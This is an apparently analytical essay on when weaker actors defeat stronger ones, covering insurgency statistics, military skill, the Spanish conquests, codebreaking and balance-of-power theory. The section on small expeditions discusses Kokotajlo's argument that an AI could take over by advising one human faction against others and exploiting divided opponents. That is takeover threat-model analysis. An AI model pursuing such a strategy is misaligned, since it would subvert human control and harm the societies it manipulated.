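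Lyall and Wilson found that more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were occupying powers and states whose opponents had foreign support. Rough terrain, which many people assume helps insurgents, made no clear difference. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04, the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry and the 101st Airborne, which worked more on foot. The comparison supported their argument, but the 4th was responsible for the area around Saddam Hussein's home town, where any division would probably have struggled.

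The larger difficulty is that armies acquired trucks and tanks while nationalism was spreading, empires were losing support and great powers were beginning to arm each other's rebels. A comparison of the periods before and after 1914 reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

Of the later studies Mehrl cites, two qualify Lyall and Wilson's claim and one rejects it. Mehrl adds a new test using armed conflicts from 1989 to 2016. It examines the deliberate killing of civilians because, Mehrl reasons, an army that cannot identify rebels will kill more bystanders. Mehrl measured mechanisation by the number of armoured fighting vehicles per hundred ground soldiers and used a statistical model that compared each conflict with itself over time.

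Government forces with more armoured vehicles per soldier did not kill clearly more or fewer civilians, but the rebels who faced them killed more. Going from no armoured vehicles to about five per hundred soldiers was associated with 190 more civilians killed by rebels in the model without control variables, and 590 more in the model with them. Mehrl suggests that vehicles reduce the information an army gets but help it to fight, and that the two effects roughly cancel out in how the army treats civilians. In this interpretation, the rebels turn to coercion because they face a stronger enemy and are losing support.

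This is some evidence against the idea that tanks are simply a handicap in such wars, but Mehrl did not study who wins them. Mechanisation changes slowly, so it is not very surprising that a model that follows each conflict over time gives an unclear result for government forces. All the conflicts took place long after the steepest fall in governments' success, so the results cannot explain that fall.

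### The end of colonial rule

MacDonald (2013) argues in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* that the fighting itself changed much less than the politics around it. In the nineteenth century, colonial powers had strong political will, local collaborators and rivals who mostly did not interfere, and they could choose which fights to take on. These advantages gave them time to recover from defeats. In the twentieth century, their publics became apathetic, the superpowers were hostile, collaborators disappeared and the empires had fewer options. MacDonald concludes that colonial powers lost more often because colonial rule had become less profitable and less legitimate.

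This account fits the calculation above better than a change in strategies does, because such political changes would help weak sides whatever strategy they used. It may also explain why great powers that would once have kept fighting began to give up, which helps answer the objection to Mack.

But colonial wars are only part of the record. Of the 23 wars since 1950 that the strong side failed to win, eight were fought by European powers against independence movements, in Algeria, Cyprus, Tunisia, Morocco, Cameroon, Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. Without those eight and Kenya, where Britain defeated the rebels, the weak side still won or drew 15 of 35 wars, or 43 percent. Six of the 15, including Korea and the Arab-Israeli wars, were between regular armies, so a theory of counterinsurgency does not apply to them. The other nine include Vietnam, Eritrea, Chechnya and the Soviet war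 in Afghanistan.

Some of the conditions that MacDonald lists were also present in those wars. China and the Soviet Union armed North Vietnam, and the United States and Pakistan armed the Afghan mujahideen. The governments that the Americans and the Soviets supported struggled to keep the loyalty of their own people. Political change therefore seems the most plausible explanation for most of the trend, but it is also the hardest to test, because so much changed at once. If it is right, some of the weak side's success after 1945 was specific to the period when empires were breaking up, and that rate of success may not continue.

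### Wars since 2003

The 2005 book leaves out the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq because they were too recent. Lyall and Wilson's data stop in 2005, and Mehrl's run to 2016 but do not record who won. For later wars, we have to rely on individual cases.

Afghanistan is the most striking case. The summary of Arreguin-Toft's book treats it as a war that the United States won in a few months, which was a reasonable view at the time. In 2001 the Taliban defended cities and front lines against American bombing and Afghan ground forces, and collapsed in about two months. They then fought as guerrillas for most of two decades, with a refuge in Pakistan. American troop numbers peaked at about 100,000 in 2010–11. In February 2020 the United States agreed to leave, and on 15 August 2021 the Taliban entered Kabul. The Afghan government had some 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, but most had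 stopped fighting.

The Taliban lost when they fought directly and won when they fought indirectly, as Arreguin-Toft would expect. But Mack could point out that they never defeated the American army in a major battle, and that by 2020 few Americans thought the war had been worth fighting. The collapse of the Kabul government is a clear case of MacDonald's vanishing collaborators, and the American forces were also highly mechanised. The war supports the view that strength is no guarantee, but it does little to distinguish between the explanations.

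Other weak sides have lost. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, in a campaign that killed thousands of civilians. Russia returned to Chechnya in 1999, three years after withdrawing in defeat, and took back control after flattening much of the Chechen capital. Islamic State tried to hold cities in Iraq and Syria like a conventional power, and by March 2019 a coalition of local forces and foreign air forces had taken all of its territory. Arreguin-Toft's list counts both the Tamil rebellion and the first Chechen war as failures for the strong side, but such results can reverse within a few years, in favour of either side.

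The war in Ukraine fits his theory badly. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, it had about three times as many people as Ukraine and more than four times as many soldiers, or an advantage of roughly seven to one on his measure. Both sides fought mainly with regular armies, so Russia should have won quickly. Instead it failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the north of the country within weeks. His measure leaves out skill, as well as the Western weapons and intelligence that helped Ukraine.

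### What the weak side wins

The weak side in these wars seldom defeats the strong side militarily. Mack observes that the great powers in the cases he studied neither won nor lost militarily, and that their own territory was never in danger. The battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 ended French rule in Indochina, but it involved only 3 percent of the French forces there. France could have sent another army, but the government no longer had the political support to do so.

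France and the United States can still be said to have lost, because they were fighting for political objectives and did not achieve them. The United States wanted an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, and that state ceased to exist in 1975. North Vietnam won by this standard, even though far more Vietnamese than Americans died. The United States was far superior throughout if the measure is instead how much harm each side could do to the other.

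The United States could also have used much more force in Vietnam. As Arreguin-Toft reports, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded in 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point would have meant something close to genocide. The United States lost partly because it was unwilling to go that far and partly because it feared a war with China. A more ruthless state with no such rival to fear might have won the same war, at least for a time.

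The record of asymmetric conflict is therefore good evidence that a strong state cannot count on governing hostile people with the sacrifices it is willing to make, but much weaker evidence that weaker sides can overthrow stronger ones. Some have taken territory from a nominally stronger state, as Japan did from China in 1895, but most successful insurgents were trying to make a foreign army leave.

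A foreign army can leave because it has somewhere else to go. About a million European settlers lived in Algeria, and for many of them it was their only home. When de Gaulle prepared to give up Algeria, some settlers formed a terrorist organisation and fought the French state to stop him. Mack notes that the French army's last task in Algeria was to hunt down that organisation's members.

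## The view that skill and coordination count for more than size

Insurgents who beat a stronger army usually do so by outlasting it. People who put skill and coordination first think that a small side can even defeat a large one in open battle, and sometimes take over its whole country, because it makes better decisions or its members work together better. If they are right, comparing resources may be a poor way to predict who will end up in charge.

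### How armies use what they have

The best-known modern case for skill is *Military Power* (2004), by the political scientist Stephen Biddle. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes how Biddle sorted earlier explanations of victory by whether they focused on troops and money, technology, or force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses what it has. Scholars of international relations mostly ignored force employment, and mathematical modellers of combat often left it out because they thought nobody could measure it.

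Biddle starts from the fact that weapons have become steadily more lethal since about 1900, so soldiers who cross open ground in a mass will die. By 1918, armies had learned to survive by using a set of methods he calls the modern system. Attackers advance in small groups from cover to cover while others fire to keep the defenders' heads down, and infantry, artillery and tanks support one another. Defenders spread out in depth and keep reserves, so an attacker who breaks through the first line meets another. An army that has mastered these methods is much less exposed to its enemy's weapons. But the methods require junior officers to make their own decisions, which an autocratic government may not want to allow, as Owens (2006) points out in *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book.

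Biddle tested the theory on the German offensive of March 1918, the British attack near Caen in July 1944 and the Gulf War of 1991, three operations in which numbers or technology should have explained the result. In 1918, when machine guns and trenches had supposedly made a breakthrough impossible, the German army advanced about 65 kilometres in two weeks without a large advantage in numbers. Near Caen, the British had far more tanks and aircraft, but the Germans defended in depth, and the British gained about eleven kilometres and lost several hundred tanks. Biddle also ran statistical tests and computer simulations, and Owens reports that his theory did better than its rivals in all of them.

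Biddle's most detailed case is the Gulf War. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) asked how a coalition of 795,000 troops could defeat an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lose only 240 people. That is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The best published forecast of coalition deaths was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

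In the Battle of 73 Easting, an American troop of nine tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles ran into the main position of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. In about 40 minutes, the troop hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. Together with two neighbouring troops, it destroyed a brigade, and Iraqi fire killed one American.

Biddle argues that the usual explanations don't fit. Bombing had not disarmed the Iraqis, since about 2,000 of their tanks survived it, at least 600 of them in units that fought back. The German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Some Republican Guard infantry at 73 Easting still had the will to fight, since they hid until the Americans had driven past and then fired rockets from behind. Better tanks cannot be the whole explanation either, because the US Marines used an older model without heat-sensing sights and lost fewer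 tanks than the Army did.

His own explanation is that skill and technology multiplied each other. Iraqi crews had piled loose sand around their tanks, for example, which did not stop shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Errors like this let the new weapons work as well as they did on a test range. He argues that without the errors, coalition losses would probably have reached the pre-war forecasts despite the technology. But earlier armies had been just as clumsy without losing so badly, so the errors alone do not explain the defeat either. He tested this reasoning with a computer reconstruction of the battle, in which he could change one feature and rerun it.

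This is good evidence that skill matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that it matters more than size, because the coalition was also much richer than Iraq and had more troops in the area. Reviewers disagree about how much weight Biddle gives to force employment. Owens reads him as calling it the key to victory, while another review, *Military Power* (2005), describes him as giving it as big a role as numbers and technology.

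Owens also raises the objection that Germany lost both world wars, although most military historians think its army fought better than its opponents. The offensive of March 1918 succeeded on the battlefield, but Germany asked for an armistice that autumn. In Owens's account, the Allies' greater resources and bad German strategy outweighed the army's skill. One could reply that skill includes choosing whom to fight, which Germany did very badly.

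### Where skill comes from

Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, argues that an army's skill comes mainly from a developed economy. Training uses up fuel, ammunition and machinery. The engine of the T-62 tank reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the Soviet army kept its weapons in storage and brought them out for exercises once or twice a year.

A large defence budget doesn't make up for a backward economy. In the mid-1930s Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but its income per head was about the same as Britain's in the mid-nineteenth century. Italy entered the Second World War with tanks that weighed 3.5 tons and carried two machine guns.

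To test the argument, Beckley used 381 battles since 1900 that Biddle and Stephen Long had studied in 2004. The outcome measured is the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. Biddle and Long had found that better-educated armies did better, some cultures fought better than others, and democracy was a handicap. Beckley repeated their analysis with one more factor, the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income per head. A negative number in the table means that the attacker suffers fewer casualties for each one it inflicts.

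| Attacker's share of the two sides' total | Effect without income | Effect with income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | – | −1.89* |
| Schooling | −1.13* | −0.26 |
| Democracy score | 0.36* | 0.72* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Both analyses cover 223 battles.

The numbers refer to the logarithm of the ratio. If both sides are equally rich, the attacker's share is 0.5, and if the attacker is three times as rich, it is 0.75. This 0.25 increase lowers the logarithm by 0.47, which multiplies the ratio by about 0.62 (taking natural logarithms). An attacker that would have lost 1,000 soldiers for every 1,000 it killed or wounded would instead lose about 620. The effect of schooling and the supposed advantages of Western over Buddhist armies and of Israel over its Arab neighbours nearly disappear once the analysis includes income.

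The result is less secure than it looks. When Beckley measured development by energy use or by iron and steel production per head, the effect became insignificant once the analysis also included culture. Adding income raises the share of variation the model explains from 42 to only 46 percent. The 223 battles also come disproportionately from the two world wars and the Arab–Israeli wars, so the number of independent cases is much smaller.

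If Beckley is right, better troops do outfight an equal number of worse ones, but rich countries have most of the better troops. Skill would then be less of an alternative to resources than it seems. Greater numbers can also overcome skill, which he illustrates with a Finnish saying that one Finn is worth ten Russians, but an eleventh Russian may turn up.

### Democracies and divided armies

Beckley's finding on democracy contradicts Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, whose *Democracies at War* (2002) covers wars between states since 1816. Leaving out draws, they found that democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started, compared with 60 percent for dictatorships and 58 percent for regimes in between. When attacked, democracies won 63 percent of the time and dictatorships 34 percent.

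Reiter and Stam give two reasons. Elected leaders expect to lose office if they lose a war, so they start only wars they are likely to win. Soldiers from democracies also show more initiative and have better leaders. Beckley found that democratic armies did worse in battle than other armies of similar wealth, which counts against the second reason but not the first. But the 93 percent represents 14 wars out of 15, and winning by picking easy opponents shows good judgement without showing that a state can beat stronger ones.

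Jason Lyall, who co-wrote the study of mechanised armies and insurgents, looked at coordination inside armies. His *Divided Armies* (2020) covers 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 and examines how each state had treated the ethnic groups that its soldiers came from. He gives each group a score of 0 if the state treats its members as full citizens, 0.5 if it discriminates against them and 1 if it uses violence against them. An army's inequality is the average of these scores, weighted by each group's share of the soldiers:

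inequality = *p*₁*t*₁ + *p*₂*t*₂ + …

Here *p* is a group's share of the army and *t* is its score. If 60 percent of the soldiers are full citizens, 30 percent face discrimination and 10 percent come from a group that the state has attacked, the army scores 0.25.

Lyall found that the more unequal an army was, the more likely it was to lose more soldiers than it killed. Soldiers in unequal armies deserted or changed sides more often, and their commanders more often placed units behind the front to shoot those who ran away. Lyall's theory fits well with Biddle's. An unequal army finds it hard to use the modern system because a commander who expects soldiers to desert will not send them forward in small groups on their own.

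One of Lyall's cases is the Mahdist state in Sudan. Under its founder, the Mahdi, an army drawn from many tribes destroyed an Egyptian force of about 10,000 in 1883 and took Khartoum in 1885. The Mahdi died that year, and his successor favoured his own people and repressed others. In 1898, at Omdurman, the Mahdist army lost 11,000 men and killed 49. Lyall treats the Mahdi's death as a natural experiment, because it changed how the state treated its soldiers without changing much else about the state. But the army the Mahdists faced in 1898 was also much better armed and trained than the Egyptian force of 1883. Beckley uses Omdurman to show what machine guns and modern rifles could do.

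### Small expeditions that took over empires

The studies of battles mostly compare armies of broadly comparable size, but in the early sixteenth century a few hundred Europeans at a time fought states with millions of people. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three of these expeditions to dispute a common argument about AI. The argument is that an AI that began in a laboratory with few resources would need something like godlike technology to take over the world, because it would have to become stronger than everyone else combined.

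| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Aztec Empire | Inca Empire | Port states of the Indian Ocean |
| Main dates | 1519–21 | 1532–33, with resistance until 1572 | 1506–15 |
| Europeans | About 500 at the start, 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at the start | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 at the final siege | Inca factions and subject peoples | Local troops in many battles |
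| Epidemics | Smallpox from 1520 | One before he arrived | Not important |
| Control afterwards | Central Mexico, at first through native lords | Cuzco and much of the Andes, at first through puppet rulers | Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, but little inland territory |

Cortés took the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlan, and ruled through him for some months. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés came back the next May with an enormous allied army and took the city in August. Pizarro arranged a meeting with the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, then ambushed his retinue and captured him. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards chose as a puppet, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he failed to retake the Inca capital.

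Albuquerque instead aimed to hold enough fortified ports to control trade across the Indian Ocean. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that better technology was enough for conquest. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the Europeans had gained from experience. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for decades, whereas Atahualpa had never dealt with people like the Spanish.

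Kokotajlo later described conquest as persuading people to obey. In his account, a conqueror has to become a better Schelling point than the other claimants. A Schelling point is an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. If enough local rulers expect the newcomer to win, it makes sense for each of them to join.

A hypothetical example shows why this undermines the argument about combined power. Suppose an empire has 40 units of strength, and three resentful neighbours have 10, 15 and 20. A newcomer with 2 units faces a combined strength of 85. But if all three neighbours join the newcomer, their side has 47 units against the empire's 40. The newcomer only needs to belong to a coalition that is stronger than its next opponent.

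After the victory, the newcomer still has 2 units in a coalition of 47, so it is not obvious why its allies should obey it. In Mexico, the allies seem to have obeyed the Spaniards because they distrusted one another, more Spaniards kept arriving, and epidemics went on killing the native population for the rest of the century.

### Epidemics, allies and ports

Disease is the most common objection to Kokotajlo's account. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a very large share of the population, perhaps as much as half in some places, including Moctezuma's successor. In Peru an epidemic, probably smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca ruler and his heir. Their deaths set off a civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived a few years later.

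Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but dropped that limit after reading three history books. He points out that neither plague nor civil war contributed to Albuquerque's success. The size of the Inca army also gives his view some support. If Atahualpa had 40,000 soldiers near the meeting place, which is a low estimate, even a tenth of them would have outnumbered Pizarro's men by more than twenty to one. But an epidemic that kills the ruler and starts a war of succession damages coordination as well as reducing numbers, and Pizarro exploited the damage to coordination.

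The timing of smallpox in Mexico is evidence both for and against this view. Cortés had captured the emperor and won his most important allies before the disease arrived, so he did not need it to get that far. But the Aztecs had also driven him out of their capital before it arrived, and his final victory came afterwards.

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), objects to describing these wars as the work of a few hundred Spaniards, because the native allies had their own reasons for fighting. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and they and the Spaniards each used the other against the Aztecs. Restall also thinks the Spanish announced their conquests long before they had finished them. The last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697.

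This fits Kokotajlo's idea of conquest as diplomacy quite well. Surprisingly, the smallest member of the coalition ended up dominant.

The size of the technological lead is also disputed. The military historian John Guilmartin argued that steel swords and horses mattered more than guns in Peru. The Incas could not counter either on open ground, although both were very old technologies in Europe and Asia. If he is right, the technological gap in the American cases was larger than Kokotajlo allows, and Albuquerque's case is the better test of how much cunning mattered.

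But Albuquerque conquered much less. J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian states in this period. The Portuguese did well at sea, where the large Asian empires had few interests, and were careful not to provoke those empires on land. They held Goa until 1961, but Goa was a port with some land around it. Portugal, with little more than a million people, could not have governed India, and its rulers mostly did not try to.

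In 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it, though Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by then. Without Aden the Portuguese could never fully close the old trade route through Egypt, and by the middle of the century a large share of the spice trade was passing along it again.

### The expeditions that failed

Three successes are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking them. He argues that three conquerors from the same small region in the same few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. After a talk, somebody asked him about conquistadors who failed, and he guessed that there were half a dozen to a dozen parties, most of which found little and starved.

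Several of the failures are well documented, and not all of them were about starvation.

| Leader and target | Years | Europeans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán | 1517 | About 110 | Maya forces killed about half, and he died of his wounds |
| Ponce de León, Florida | 1521 | About 200 | Local warriors fatally wounded him, and the colonists left |
| Montejo, Yucatán | 1527–35 | About 400 at the start | Two attempts failed, and the Spaniards withdrew |
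| Narváez, Florida | 1528–36 | About 300 inland | Four men reached Mexico |
| De Soto, south-eastern North America | 1539–43 | About 600 | He died, and about half his men got out |

These men had much the same weapons as Cortés and Pizarro, and some had the same experience. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, and Francisco de Montejo had sailed to Mexico with Cortés. Pánfilo de Narváez had led the force, about twice the size of Cortés's own, that the governor of Cuba sent to arrest Cortés in 1520. If experience and cunning had decided the outcome, de Soto at least should have done better.

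The expeditions that failed mostly went to places without a single large state. These places had no emperor to capture and no tribute system to take over, so beating one town gave the Spaniards no power over the next. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no central ruler, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent until the 1880s. The Aztec and Inca empires were vulnerable partly because they were centralised and had many unwilling subjects. Their size gave them more resources, but it also gave the Spaniards more to take over.

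Kokotajlo's narrower claim, that a small force can occasionally take over a much larger society, still holds. Two clear cases are enough to refute the idea that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else. They don't show that a modest advantage in skill is usually sufficient, and the failures suggest that it isn't. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over without any new weapons by advising one human faction against others. Judging by the historical record, its chances would depend heavily on how divided its opponents were and whether there was a central authority to capture.

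The conquistadors themselves were badly divided, which Kokotajlo finds astonishing. Cortés had to fight other Spaniards in the middle of his campaign, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in which he was killed. Their success suggests that a conqueror doesn't need to be well coordinated, as long as the other side is less coordinated.

### Codebreaking in the Battle of the Atlantic

The Incas had little time to learn how the Spaniards fought, though by 1536 they had begun to trap horsemen in narrow valleys. In a longer contest between more equal opponents, an advantage in skill may disappear suddenly when the other side changes its methods. This happened more than once in the Second World War, when German submarines, or U-boats, tried to cut Britain off from North America.

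German commanders directed the U-boats by radio and enciphered their messages with the Enigma machine. In the spring of 1941 the Royal Navy captured Enigma settings and code books from several German vessels. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could then read the messages fast enough for the navy to steer convoys away from the U-boats. U-boats sank more than 300,000 tons of shipping in June 1941 but only about 100,000 in July.

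On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats started using a cipher machine with a fourth rotor, one of the wheels that scramble the letters. Bletchley Park could read almost none of their messages for the next ten months. It started reading them again that December, with the help of documents from a sinking submarine, U-559. Two British sailors drowned while retrieving the documents. German codebreakers, meanwhile, were reading much of what the Allied navies sent in their convoy cipher.

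It is hard to say how much difference each change made. Sinkings rose steeply in early 1942, but mainly because the United States had entered the war and at first let merchant ships sail along its coast without escorts. By early 1943 Germany had so many U-boats in the Atlantic that the Allies often could not route a convoy around all of them, even when they knew the U-boats' positions. In March 1943 the Allies lost access again for about nine days, and U-boats sank 22 ships from two convoys.

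Two months later Germany lost 41 U-boats, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic. Codebreaking helped the Allies find U-boats, but they still needed aircraft and warships to sink them. By then the Allies had better radar, and enough long-range aircraft, escorts and small aircraft carriers to cover the whole route. The codebreaking also relied on industry, since the United States was building more than a hundred large machines to test settings for the four-rotor Enigma.

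The advantage also depended on the Germans not knowing about it. Dönitz suspected several times that the Allies were reading his messages, but his experts told him that Enigma was safe and he blamed radar or spies. The German navy went on using Enigma until the end of the war. The Allies were also slow to notice that the Germans were reading their convoy cipher, and replaced it only in June 1943.

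## The view that a lead provokes opposition and wears away

In the Battle of the Atlantic, an advantage in codebreaking could disappear overnight when the other side changed its ciphers. A state that wants to stay dominant has to hold its advantages for decades, which gives rivals much longer to respond. Many scholars of international relations think that rivals nearly always do respond, and that their opposition tends to wear the lead away.

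People who hold this view usually have two mechanisms in mind. Balancing means arming or allying against a state that threatens to dominate the others, and it depends on rivals fearing the leader. Diffusion is the spread of a technology or method from its first holder to others. It doesn't require fear, because a friendly state may copy a good idea as readily as a hostile one.

### Coalitions against the leader

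The best-known argument for balancing is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after its own survival. If one state grows much stronger than the rest, the others cannot be sure what it will do with its strength, so they build up their own forces or form alliances against it. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Waltz's short version, "success leads to failure", but argues that states often join the stronger side to share the spoils. Italy did this in June 1940, when it declared war on France, which Germany had nearly beaten.

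Europe's history seems to support Waltz. Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each came close enough to dominating the continent to frighten the other great powers, and each ended up fighting a coalition. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined alliances over the last five centuries and found that coalitions often formed against the leading power in Europe. In an earlier study, which went back to 1495, they had found that this tendency was strong only when the leader had about a third or more of the great powers' military capability.

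By contrast, Levy and Thompson found that states seldom formed coalitions against the leading sea power, and the larger its lead was, the fewer and smaller those coalitions were. More states allied with it than against it. They argue that this is because a state with a strong army may annex its neighbours' land, while a sea power mostly wants access to markets.

That is plausible, but rivals may also leave a sea power alone because they think a challenge is hopeless. Fleets meet in open water, where no mountains or fortresses help the smaller side, so a moderate lead in ships can give a large advantage. But rivals do sometimes challenge the leading sea power. France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain during the American War of Independence, and Britain lost thirteen colonies.

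The theory does much worse outside modern Europe, even on land. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of ancient and non-European systems of states, including Assyria and its neighbours, ancient India, the rise of Rome, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. In these systems, one state repeatedly came to dominate most of the others. The book counts a system as dominated even if some states stay independent, so Rome qualifies despite the Parthian Empire and the Germanic tribes. A stricter definition would produce fewer cases. But if balancing nearly always worked, Rome's neighbours should have stopped it long before it controlled the whole Mediterranean.

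Kaufman and his co-editors also discuss the idea that Europe's balance of power survived because powers from its edges, chiefly Russia and the United States, kept joining in to oppose the strongest state. A global system has no edges from which new powers could join.

### Why balancing fails

Suppose the leading state has 40 units of strength and six others have 10 each. Any five of the six are together stronger than the leader, so each can hope to stay at home while the other five fight. If two states free ride in this way, the other four are no stronger than the leader.

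Uncertainty about who the main threat is makes cooperation harder still. Several states may be growing at once, and a government may reasonably fear a weaker neighbour more than a stronger state far away. By the time governments agree, some possible allies may be gone.

What happens next depends on how much of a conquered state's strength the conqueror can use. Let *a* be the share it adds to its own. After *n* conquests, the leader is stronger than all the remaining states combined if

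40 + 10*an* > 10(6 − *n*)

| What the leader gains from each conquest | Leader after two conquests | Remaining four states |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 units | 60 | 40 |
| 5 units | 50 | 40 |
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| A loss of 5 units to garrisons and revolts | 30 | 40 |

A conqueror that absorbs half of what it takes is safe from any coalition after two victories. One that loses 5 units with each conquest keeps getting weaker, and is stronger than the remaining states combined only once a single state is left. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that expansion eventually brings growing losses of this kind, partly because strength declines with distance.

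### Qin and Napoleon

Qin, a state on the western edge of ancient China, overcame both balancing and the costs of expansion. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares Qin with the states of early modern Europe. For more than three centuries after 656 BC, the Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would expect. Five of them tried in turn to dominate the rest, and all failed. But by 221 BC, Qin had conquered all its main rivals.

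Qin had long been one of the weaker great powers. In 356 BC it began reforms. It took most of them from other states but applied them more thoroughly. It replaced noblemen with appointed officials whose authority reached down to individual households. It gave land to all registered men, taxed nearly everything they produced above subsistence and conscripted them. Before the reforms, Qin had started 7 percent of the wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of the 51.

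These 51 wars drew only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. The six remaining powers were also busy fighting one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. Another state, Qi, was stronger than Qin until 288 BC, and an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC. Qin was clearly the main threat only after that, when most of the others were too weak to do much about it.

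Qin also worked hard to break up alliances. In 312 BC it promised the king of Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. He broke with Qi, but Qin gave him only six li. In 247 BC an alliance led by a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

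Qin dealt with distance by taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign. It turned conquered states into its own prefectures and counties. This was easier because those states, like the Aztec and Inca empires, already had officials and tax systems that a conqueror could take over. Qin's armies also killed so many defeated soldiers that the losing states could not recover. By about 257 BC Qin held roughly half the territory in the system, and its six rivals combined were no longer a match for it.

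Napoleon started with more people than Qin, since France had about 25 million and all the Chinese states together had perhaps 20 million. But allies supplied about half of the 600,000 troops he took into Russia in 1812. Qin had raised an army of the same reported size from its own population to attack Chu, though ancient troop numbers are often exaggerated, so the comparison is rough. Because Napoleon needed Prussia and Austria as allies, he could not destroy their armies for good, and both turned on him in 1813. Britain paid his enemies and was out of his reach. Hui adds that France's sudden transformation after the Revolution alarmed everyone, whereas Qin did not look especially dangerous for decades.

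Some scholars say that overexpansion, rather than balancing by other states, defeated Napoleon, since much of Europe had cooperated with him while he was winning. The two causes are hard to separate, since he attacked Russia largely because it had stopped enforcing his trade embargo against Britain, the one great power that had opposed him almost continuously.

The comparison suggests that balancing works if it starts early enough and if conquest brings only modest gains. It also suggests that there may be a point after which balancing no longer works. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, whose work Stuenkel (2015) reviews, argued with the post-Cold War United States in mind that beyond a certain concentration of power, the usual constraints on the leading state largely stop working. No alliance of great powers formed against the United States in the 1990s or 2000s, although it was far stronger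 than any other state.

Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), replied that other states were balancing by quieter means. Some used diplomacy and international law to restrain the United States. Others practised what he calls economic prebalancing, concentrating on closing the economic and technological gap before risking an arms race. China's behaviour fits this description fairly well, since it grew richer for decades before it built a navy that could challenge America's near the Chinese coast. But China would have wanted to grow richer even without rivals. If ordinary economic growth counts as balancing, it is hard to see what evidence could show that balancing had failed.

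### How military innovations spread

A rival that copies the leader's methods may not need allies. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the speed of copying depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Rich states catch up quickly when money is the main obstacle, but the first adopter can stay ahead for much longer when a force has to promote different officers and give up methods it is proud of.

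HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in December 1906, is an example of expensive hardware that spread fast. It had ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. It made older battleships look obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Germany started building its first ship of the new type in 1907 and had it in service in October 1909. Japan and the United States were planning similar ships before Britain finished it.

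Brazil seems to have found it easier to buy dreadnoughts than to build a navy that could run them. It had no shipyard that could build one, so it bought two from British firms and received the first in January 1910. That November the sailors mutinied over flogging and turned their guns on Rio de Janeiro.

Britain's lead in design therefore lasted about three years. Once rivals had copied the design, the contest again depended on money and shipyards. Britain was ahead in both, so it outbuilt Germany and still had the larger fleet when war began in 1914.

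Aircraft carriers have spread much more slowly. A navy needs a great deal of money to acquire them, and must also learn to operate aircraft at sea and organise the rest of the fleet around them. More than a century after the first carriers, only the American navy has more than three large ones. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to suicide bombing, which is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights. Many newer groups adopted it, while older ones with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, mostly did not.

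### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In those four years, the United States produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods.

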